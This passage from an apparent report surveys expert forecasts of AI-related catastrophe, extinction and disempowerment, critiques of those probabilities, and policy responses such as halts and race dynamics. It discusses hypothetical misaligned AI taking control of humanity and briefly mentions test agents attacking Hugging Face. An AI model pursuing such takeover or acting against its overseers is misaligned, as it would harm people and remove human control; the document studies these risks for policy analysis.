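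The 12% figures are for a catastrophe by 2030, which the study defines as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore qualify, and the study does not show how much of the 12% comes from deaths. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported the figures in an article about AI leaders' private fear of a "killer pathogen", so readers could easily mistake them for the chance of an engineered plague.

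"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, while "Dangerous capabilities" also includes misaligned AI and accidents. Misalignment also has its own category, which the experts gave a 9% chance of catastrophe with precautions and about 17% without. These are the study's best figures for an AI acting on its own, but they include harm done without weapons. Because the categories overlap, adding their figures would count some disasters twice.

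The estimates may well be too high. They are averages, so a few very worried people can raise them a lot. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the average is 9.9%, although the typical answer is 1%. Experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, which are probably the ones that worry them most. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no precautions are taken. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85% or more. The researchers warn against this conclusion, because the risks are probably correlated and the experts were never asked about the total. Still, people who judge one risk at a time may not notice what their answers imply together.

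The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) sets a much higher threshold. In May and June 2026 the Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Today that would mean over 800 million deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 killed roughly 15 million people in 2020 and 2021. A similar pandemic would cause about fifteen times as many deaths as the Delphi study's threshold requires, but less than a fiftieth of the number the Institute's requires.

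The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

| Deadline | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid case, AI can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, which is closer to superintelligence than the conditions in most other surveys. The right-hand column is therefore the most relevant to what would follow if superintelligence arrived soon. But these figures don't separate misaligned AI from human misuse, and respondents disagreed about how far AI would be involved in other disasters. Some argued that it would soon be involved in every route to catastrophe. On that view, a nuclear war might count as AI-related because the generals had consulted an AI.

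In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance to a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Respondents mostly expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and mentioned deliberate human use of AI as a weapon less often. The Delphi figures probably also include much damage of this kind, since they have the same financial threshold.

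### Epidemics that people cause

Forecasts about biological weapons are more specific. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written examination on practical laboratory problems.

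These are annual figures, so they look smaller than forecasts for 2050 or 2100. A constant annual chance of 0.3% would add up to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% to about 14%. But 100,000 deaths is a much lower threshold than 10% of humanity.

Specialists also thought precautions would greatly reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Both measures are aimed at people. Checking a customer's identity might also hinder a misaligned AI, but protecting a model against its users would do little if the model itself were the danger.

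Most participants did not expect an AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the specialists' answers implied that their estimate should then rise to 1.5%. But later that year, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) put a similar question to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and the median was again 0.3%. The second panel contained different people, so the result doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. It is also possible that people who imagine a future AI passing a difficult test imagine everything else it might be able to do, but can see what a real model still can't do once it passes.

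Parry and colleagues counted accidents, such as laboratory leaks, as well as attacks. Their event also included outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. If the panel was right about the total, even 0.3% therefore overestimates the risk of a deliberate attack. A quarter of the panel said 0.005% or less, while another quarter said 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

### Extinction and permanent loss of control

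Before these surveys, the best-known forecasts came from the Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest. As 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* explains, participants gave separate forecasts for extinction and for catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity within five years. The specialists put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

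*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* shows that whether AI or nuclear weapons rank as the greater risk depends on the outcome being forecast. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and AI a 2.13% chance, but they considered AI roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. These answers are consistent if, as the RAND team concluded, a nuclear war would leave many survivors, whereas a hostile AI might go on pursuing them. The lowest figure of all was the superforecasters' 0.0001%, or one in a million, for extinction caused by AI by 2030.

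Surveys of AI researchers produce higher estimates. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences about AI's future several times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5% in each of four versions of the question. DailyAI reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version, put the chance at 10% or more.

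The main question asked researchers about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so someone who expected AI to rule over a large living population could give a high number. One version asked only about cases in which humans cannot control advanced AI. Its median was 10%, against 5% for the version that allowed any cause, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected their answers. A vivid description of how something might happen tends to make it seem more likely. AI researchers also specialize in building AI, which does not make them experts on weapons or long-range forecasting.

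In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from misaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These figures include permanent losses short of extinction. He presents them as his best judgement and says they could easily be three times too high or too low. His AI figure is one of the few forecasts that clearly concern an AI pursuing its own aims. His pandemic figure covers all engineered diseases, whether or not AI is involved.

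In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) finds very little argument for Ord's 1-in-30 figure. Ord describes accidental releases from laboratories, but these suggest pandemics on the scale of 1918 at most, which nobody thinks have a 1-in-30 chance of ending civilisation. A thousand-page American review of research that makes viruses more dangerous modelled at most 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity. Ord lists the Soviet programme's staff and stockpiles but omits its failures to produce a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a war. He also asks what will happen when a group like Aum Shinrikyo can make a pandemic. Thorstad replies that this question is not an argument, and that Ord would need to show that such a group could soon do it.

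He also criticises Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, arguing that Covid-19 could happen 10,000 times without ending civilisation. A commenter pointed out that the 10,000 pandemics should be random ones, some far more lethal than Covid-19. The commenter added that Ord's estimate covers the biology of 2085 as well as today's, and that nobody can provide evidence from 2085.

Thorstad shows that readers have no good reason to treat 1 in 30 as a finding, but what they should believe instead is less clear. He argues for a much lower number from past experience, including a fossil record with only one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on a small island. That experience is strong evidence about natural diseases, but not about designed ones.

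Individual researchers also give numbers in interviews and posts. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, speaks of a risk of "more than 10%" to express how worried he is. This is a well-informed opinion, but only one person's. If ten colleagues give similar numbers after years of talking to each other, their estimates are not independent.

The following table sets the main figures side by side, with the cause that each one covers.

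| Who answered, and when | Event | Deadline | Estimate | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21%; 12% with precautions | People using AI |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | The same | 2030 | 21.5%; 12% with precautions | Mixed |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | The same | 2030 | About 17%; 9% with precautions | Misaligned AI |
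| AI experts, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow; 10% if rapid | Mixed |
| Biology and biosecurity specialists, 2025 study | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | During 2028 | 0.3%; 1.5% if AI matches top virologists | People, with or without AI |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Varied with the question | Median of 5% or more | Mostly mixed |
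| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Within a century | 1 in 10 | Misaligned AI |

### Why the experts disagree

Much of the disagreement remains even when people answer the same question. In the 2022 tournament, participants spent four months exchanging arguments, with incentives to share their best ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters changed the other group's views much, and the gap between the groups was widest on AI.

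The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later, smaller and more intensive project, in which 22 people, some worried and some sceptical, worked together to find out why they disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, so an AI takeover that left a large, prosperous population alive would not have counted.

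The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. The answer to one of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. They agreed surprisingly well about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do severe harm in that time, such as a large fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. Many of the sceptics seem to think that serious trouble is possible but will take much longer, or stop short of extinction.

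In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into chains of premises. Each premise was a current fact, a forecast, a definition, a claim about cause and effect, or a judgement about what is good. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the premises that clashed.

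Their results suggest that the two sides disagree mostly about forecasts and cause and effect, and much less about current facts or values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do today, and both care about human extinction. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread quickly, so that nobody stays ahead for long, and thinks people will develop countermeasures as they have against earlier technologies. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He expects AI systems to keep modifying themselves, and thinks a single failure could be final. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people will get a second chance. The same questions divide Buterin from Kokotajlo and Kraus from Yudkowsky.

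Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and what they say in an interview may not be what convinced them. The models also had to fill in what the guests left unstated, including at least one premise in about three quarters of the arguments and about a third of the claims about cause and effect. Koçak and colleagues had two people check the results for thirty speakers, which is a useful test but covers only a small part of the material. Their main finding is more believable because the Institute's project reached a similar conclusion by a completely different method.

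If the disagreement is mostly about forecasts and causes, evidence should eventually reduce it. But people also interpret the same evidence differently. Neither Cotra nor Misra disputed what the agents had done in the attack on Hugging Face, but Cotra called it a warning shot and Misra blamed the test.

Some of the disagreement is also about when powerful AI will arrive. In the tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI when they assumed that AI with general human abilities would exist by 2070. In the 2026 survey, experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 five times as high in the rapid case as in the slow one. Effects of this size are far too small to explain the gap between 0.12% and 20%, a factor of more than 160. Most of the remaining difference must come from differing views on what a powerful AI would do and whether anyone could stop it.

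### Why nobody can score these forecasts in time

The usual way to judge forecasters is to compare many of their predictions with what happened. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should occur. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to score them.

If humanity reached 2100 without an AI catastrophe, that would be only weak evidence that the sceptics were right. The sceptics gave this outcome a probability of 99.88%, and the worried group gave it 80%. Someone who started out giving each group a 50% chance of having the right number should, by Bayes' rule, raise their confidence in the sceptics to 0.9988 ÷ (0.9988 + 0.80), or about 56%.

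Forecasts that cover a few years can at least show who is good at judging AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. In July 2025, an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters at 2.3%.

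This is only a weak reason to trust the specialists' higher estimates of danger. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about new climate technology. More importantly, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no relationship between people's accuracy so far and how much risk they expected by 2100. Predicting how quickly AI will learn mathematics is also a different skill from predicting whether it will turn on people or whether an attack would succeed.

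Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It would score just as well every year until the first catastrophe, so a good record of this kind is no reason to rule one out.

In biology, forecasters expected AI to master the virology examination years later than it did, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners in the Cambridge laboratory trial. The median virologist expected 40% of the beginners with AI to complete the core tasks, the median superforecaster expected 16%, and 5.2% did. With so few forecasters in each group, the difference between virologists and superforecasters could be due to chance. The errors about the examination and the trial fit the view that AI is gaining knowledge faster than most people expected, while a lack of practical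 skill remains a serious obstacle.

The result changed their estimates of the danger modestly. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents' answers also moved closer together, but this may partly be because they copied one another, since they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the result.

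The tournament's next set of questions will close in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. If he does, the sceptics will again have underestimated the speed of AI progress, but people could still disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

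## How such scenarios should be weighed

Governments have to decide what to do about these scenarios long before anyone can check whether the forecasts were right. The simplest way to weigh a scenario is to break it into steps, such as the five conditions from ability to survival afterwards, and multiply their probabilities. The percentages in the next few paragraphs illustrate the method and are not estimates.

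If the conditions are independent, the probability of the whole scenario is 0.001% (one in 100,000) when each condition is 10% likely, about 3% when each is 50% likely, and about 59% when each is 90% likely. Making each condition nine times as likely, from 10% to 90%, therefore makes the scenario about 59,000 times as likely.

An AI might also have several ways to reach the same end. If three independent routes each have a 3.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.969³, or about 9%. A sceptic can therefore lower the total by dividing a scenario into more steps, and a pessimist can raise it by thinking of more routes. If they don't adjust the other percentages to match, the total changes without any new evidence.

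Both calculations are wrong if a single cause affects all the probabilities in them, as superintelligence would. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes vastly more capable than people. If it does, each of the five conditions has a 90% chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each condition then has a 50% chance overall. The chance that all five hold is 59% if AI becomes that capable and almost zero if it doesn't, which averages to about 30%. Multiplying the five 50% chances together would give only 3%.

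Treating the routes as independent, by contrast, overstates the total probability. The routes tend to fail together, because an AI without a harmful aim would not use any of them. If the three routes shared every weakness, the second and third would add nothing, and the total would stay at 3.1%.

Multiplying the probabilities is still valid if people estimate each one assuming the earlier conditions hold, but few can do that reliably in their heads. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) presents an online tool that sets out the possible threats as a branching tree. Users enter their own probabilities and see how much the total changes when they revise an assumption. Two people can use it to find which of their disagreements affects the total most, but not to settle who is right.

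### When a reassuring argument might be wrong

A careful calculation can produce a very low number and still be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, this is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

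where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that somebody argues that a superintelligence could never cause a catastrophe with these weapons. Suppose also that the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that the risk of catastrophe is 2% if it is. Even if the risk is zero when the argument is sound, the overall risk is 0.05 × 0.02, which is 0.1%, or one in 1,000. Checking whether the argument is sound might change this figure, but refining its details would hardly affect it.

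A 5% chance of error is not harsh by the standards of published science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny that top journals give. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes.

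Ord and colleagues distinguish between errors in a theory, in the model built from it and in the calculations. RAND's calculations about survivors are simple enough to trust. But its account of what an AI might try is a model, which three people built without any established theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower than the report's estimate. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to certainty. If extinction is 99% likely when an argument is sound and 10% likely when it is flawed, a 20% chance of a flaw lowers the estimate to about 81%. Yudkowsky and Soares's case is long and contested, so this correction applies to their estimate as much as to their critics'.

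A second argument helps a great deal if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 5% chance of being wrong have only a 0.25% chance of both being wrong, which reduces the remaining risk from 0.1% to 0.005%. RAND's doubts about extinction rest partly on the number of warheads and partly on an AI's need for people to maintain its power supply, which are fairly independent reasons. But two reports by people with the same blind spot should be counted as closer to one argument than two.

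### Small chances of an immense loss

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the probability of a loss by its size. A 0.1% chance of losing 10% of humanity comes to about 810,000 expected deaths. Reducing that risk would justify a lot of spending, even without unusual philosophical assumptions.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that even small reductions in extinction risk have "enormous expected value", because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. He takes 10¹⁶ future lives as a conservative figure, so reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million lives. Ord makes a similar argument in *The Precipice*.

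On this view, the difference between a plague that kills 99.99% of people and one that kills everyone is enormous, because 810,000 survivors might rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. Someone who counted only people alive today would see almost no difference. Philosophical views about future people therefore affect how reassuring RAND's findings are.

The usual reply is that tiny probabilities would then dominate every decision. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger demands a victim's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the victim thinks the promise is, the stranger can always offer a larger reward.

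*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the objection to acting on tiny probabilities has little to do with AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It compares the warnings about AI to those before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings against the launch, and NASA went ahead. On this view, a warning needs less evidence to deserve attention when the possible harm is great enough, and doing nothing is also a choice.

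That answer works well for AI risk as a whole, which many experts put at several per cent. It works less well for the scenario in which an AI kills everyone with one of these weapons, because the probability of that could be very small. When probabilities are that small, people can't tell which choice is safer. Pausing AI might also have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, for example by delaying a vaccine.

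Bostrom's huge numbers also depend on a long future. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in this century and in every later one. Humanity could then expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to five, a gain of one century of human life. That is extremely valuable, but far less than 10¹⁶ lives. The larger figure holds only if the danger soon falls almost to zero and stays there.

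### Precaution and what it costs

People can also argue for strong measures without counting future generations. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They write that societies already strictly regulate nuclear power and other industries for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is persuasive if the 10% is roughly right. But that figure comes from opinions about AI in general, whereas estimates of nuclear risk can draw on tests of many of the parts that might fail.

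Vermeer, who led the RAND study, argues against shutting AI down in his article for Scientific American. He says it would make sense only if people cared little about AI's benefits, and they care a great deal. He would not give up likely benefits to avoid a possible but highly uncertain catastrophe, even extinction.

Whether halting advanced AI would save lives overall depends heavily on the estimates used for its benefits and its extinction risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, then over a 20-year halt 12 million people would die whom it would have saved. If the halt removed a 1% risk of extinction, it would save 81 million expected lives, counting only people alive today. If it removed a 0.1% risk, it would save about 8 million, fewer than the 12 million lost. The lives saved and lost would be equal if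 the halt removed a risk of about 0.15%.

The sum leaves out future generations, the other benefits of AI, and the advantage that people can end a halt if it turns out to be a mistake. It also assumes that the halt removes the danger instead of postponing it. Still, it suggests that Vermeer and Scher could agree about values and reach opposite conclusions.

Some people want to build superintelligence quickly because a well-behaved one might be able to prevent engineered pandemics. But AI would probably speed up biology in general before any system could stop every attack, and in the meantime more people would know enough to start a pandemic.

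### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not use any of the experts' percentages in such a sum. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count how often similar things have happened, as insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has. The second is to use a model, as astronomers do when they combine a physical model of asteroids with data on thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable model of AI progress and politics. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

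A forecaster's past record can't show whether they exaggerate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster would score better. Someone who said 1% when the true probability was one in a million could therefore keep an excellent record for life.

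People also interpret the same probability very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

They also argue, on political grounds, that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a guess is not enough. On this view, the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI. The argument is strongest against burdensome measures, such as banning models that anyone can download, and much weaker against asking a company to test its products.

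The essay argues that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting under it objects that if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to be confident about what would increase it. The essay also calls for policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks whether they should also be helpful if the risk is high. That seems a fair addition, and it makes the test much harder to pass.

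Leaving out the probability doesn't avoid the problem either, because any decision implies a rough view of the risk. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues that explicit probabilities let people see when experts change their minds and find out who is usually right about AI progress. This is a good reason to write probabilities down, but doing so doesn't make a forecast of extinction reliable.

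*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) also recommends expressing uncertainty with two figures, Belief and Plausibility, instead of a single number. A summary by Lohn's research centre, CSET, explains them with a die that has a star on one side, no star on two others, and three sides that are unknown. The Belief that a roll will come up stars is 1/6, the probability that the evidence supports. The Plausibility is 4/6, the probability that the evidence has not ruled out. The gap between the two figures represents ignorance about the three unknown sides.

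Belief that a superintelligence would use one of these weapons would be very low, because nothing like it has happened, while Plausibility might be fairly high, because little evidence rules it out. This range describes what is known more accurately than a single figure such as 5%. But it is less helpful to an official setting a budget, because cautious people will look at the upper figure and sceptics at the lower one.

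Even these methods need a list of possible outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that with advanced AI nobody can write a complete list, so probabilities lose much of their meaning. It recommends systematically inventing plausible disasters and estimating the probability and losses of each. The exercise may reveal weaknesses people can fix, but the total estimate can't include disasters nobody imagined.

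Narayanan and Kapoor have since argued for resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from shocks whatever their source. Spare hospital beds, for example, are useful whether a disease comes from an animal, a laboratory or an AI. But societies can't recover from extinction or, by definition, from permanent disempowerment. To prevent those outcomes, resilience has to work earlier, by keeping a smaller disaster from growing.

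### Power, whoever directs it

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that people pay too much attention to whether an AI would turn against them. He thinks the danger is the power that a superintelligence would provide, whether humans or the AI itself directed it. He starts from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that there may be a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one yet, but a superintelligence might find it centuries before people would. Even if one company's AI refused to reveal it, another developer's AI might reveal it.

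This argument can convince people who find it implausible that an AI would rebel. They can reject instrumental convergence and still worry about a group like Aum Shinrikyo with a superintelligent AI advising it.

Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that humanity would control equipment, watch dangerous groups and use AI for defence. People have usually let a technology develop and dealt with problems as they appeared. Nielsen expects this approach to keep working for a while, but to fail if abilities improve faster than institutions can adapt. Experts can be badly wrong about sudden advances. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who said he spoke as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

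One of Nielsen's examples is more encouraging than he makes it sound. Some scientists had been working towards mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical artificial organisms. In 2024 many of them published a joint warning about the dangers and publicly gave up the work, before anybody had made the bacteria. They were a small group with little money at stake, so AI companies may not follow their example.

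The vulnerable world hypothesis is uncertain. Nielsen believes it is probably true, but reports that an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely, and that neither could prove the other wrong in a long exchange.

Who directs the power also matters in practice. Police can infiltrate a cult, and a dictator who wants to rule people has a reason to keep them alive. Neither fact offers much protection against a misaligned AI, although an AI that still depended on people would also have a reason to keep them alive.

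Nielsen argues that because alignment makes AI easier to sell, people who work on it bring dangerous abilities closer and do nothing about the recipes for ruin.

### Does making AI obedient make misuse easier?

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines a similar worry, that solving misalignment seems to create a risk of misuse. A misaligned system far more capable than people might take control of humanity. If the system instead does whatever its operators want, they might use it to take control themselves, which would be impossible if it ignored their instructions over the course of a long plan.

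They argue that the conflict is not inevitable, because it depends on whose interests the AI serves. An AI that gave weight to everyone's interests would not help a few people dominate the rest. It also matters whether an AI keeps its present goals or updates them whenever its operators change their minds. Operators can more easily correct an AI that updates its goals, but can more easily misuse it for the same reason.

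Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think several current techniques probably increase the risk of misuse in practice. Companies train models on human ratings to make them more helpful, and a more helpful model is also more useful to someone planning serious harm. The same training teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, but so far no company has made those refusals fully reliable. Research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it, seems to increase the risk less. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined only a few techniques in a fast-changing field, and they call their conclusion speculative.

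Even if the trade-off is real, the two risks need not cancel out. Suppose alignment research reduced the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 2% and raised the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1% to 4%. If the two never happened together, the total would fall from 11% to 6%. With other numbers the total would rise, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also expect laws, surveillance and rival powers to have more influence over people who misuse an AI than over an AI that takes control suddenly. Once an AI can overpower everyone, institutions can do little to stop it. This is a reason to accept some extra risk of misuse in exchange for a large reduction in misalignment, but that would be a bad trade if the AI's operator were already a dictator.

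### Interests and distraction

Some critics suspect that AI companies welcome warnings that their products could end the world, because the warnings make the products sound powerful and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Others say that safety organisations need frightening stories to raise money. Sceptics can also be accused of having a financial motive, since they may own shares in AI companies.

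Nielsen calls these explanations "too glib". He thinks several prominent people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have given up large sums they could have made by building AI. Sceptics may want to get rich, but they have a greater interest in staying alive. The sacrifices are fairly good evidence that the worried people are sincere, but they don't show that the worries are correct, since people also give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

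Scher and colleagues quote warnings from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI about the technology they are building. Such warnings would be risky for a company interested only in publicity, because they help people who want to shut it down. But a company risks much less by issuing a warning than it would lose by stopping development.

Motives matter most when outsiders cannot check a claim, such as a company's account of how well its safeguards worked. Campaigners have interests too. Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, whose president and co-founder together wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a rush to superintelligence, funded the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security. Readers can still check the reasoning in both documents.

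One objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI does now, such as fraud or discrimination. *Converging Risks* lists the distraction of policymakers among the concerns of people who consider AI overhyped. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a version of this objection in experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

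This is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one thing at a time. It is weaker evidence about governments, because legislatures have limited time and research agencies have fixed budgets. Testing whether governments get distracted would require comparing how officials spent their time and money before and after they took up the subject of extinction. A government that neglected arms control to prepare for a rogue AI might also end up less safe, because, as Vermeer points out, humans don't need AI's help to destroy themselves.

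### What each view recommends

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts by what they expect. Some expect humans to lose control of superintelligence. Others expect that the first country to build it will dominate the rest. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the world order. These expectations lead to very different policies.

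People who expect to lose control tend to favour a halt. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty for one led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

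Inspectors could probably enforce such limits while training needs thousands of specialised chips. If better methods let people train dangerous systems with far fewer, enforcement would become much harder. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would sacrifice useful technology, create some risk of authoritarian abuse and end the American lead. They also say the political will does not exist today. Their plan includes disrupting forbidden projects if necessary, which could be extremely dangerous in a country with nuclear weapons.

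People who expect the winner of an AI race to dominate often want to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country that races may lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of the AI. A government might fear that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or stop its missiles, and so become quicker to fire its nuclear weapons in a crisis. James Fearon, a political scientist they cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But the fear could cause a war even if he is right.

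Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve safety on its own and in cooperation with China, which in their view does not yet seem determined to race. Slower competition would reduce both misalignment and human misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and checks on customers' identities would also reduce both. Publishing a model's weights is a harder case because it helps independent safety researchers and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but also gives more people the chance to misuse the model.

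The Federation of American Scientists looks for measures that make sense under several views of AI. It recommends better testing, tighter security for models and meaningful human control over systems close to nuclear weapons. It also wants stronger public health plans, but warns that resilience does not excuse neglecting preventable risks. Vermeer similarly recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and investment in AI safety. Nielsen favours speeding up defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones, much as Buterin does.

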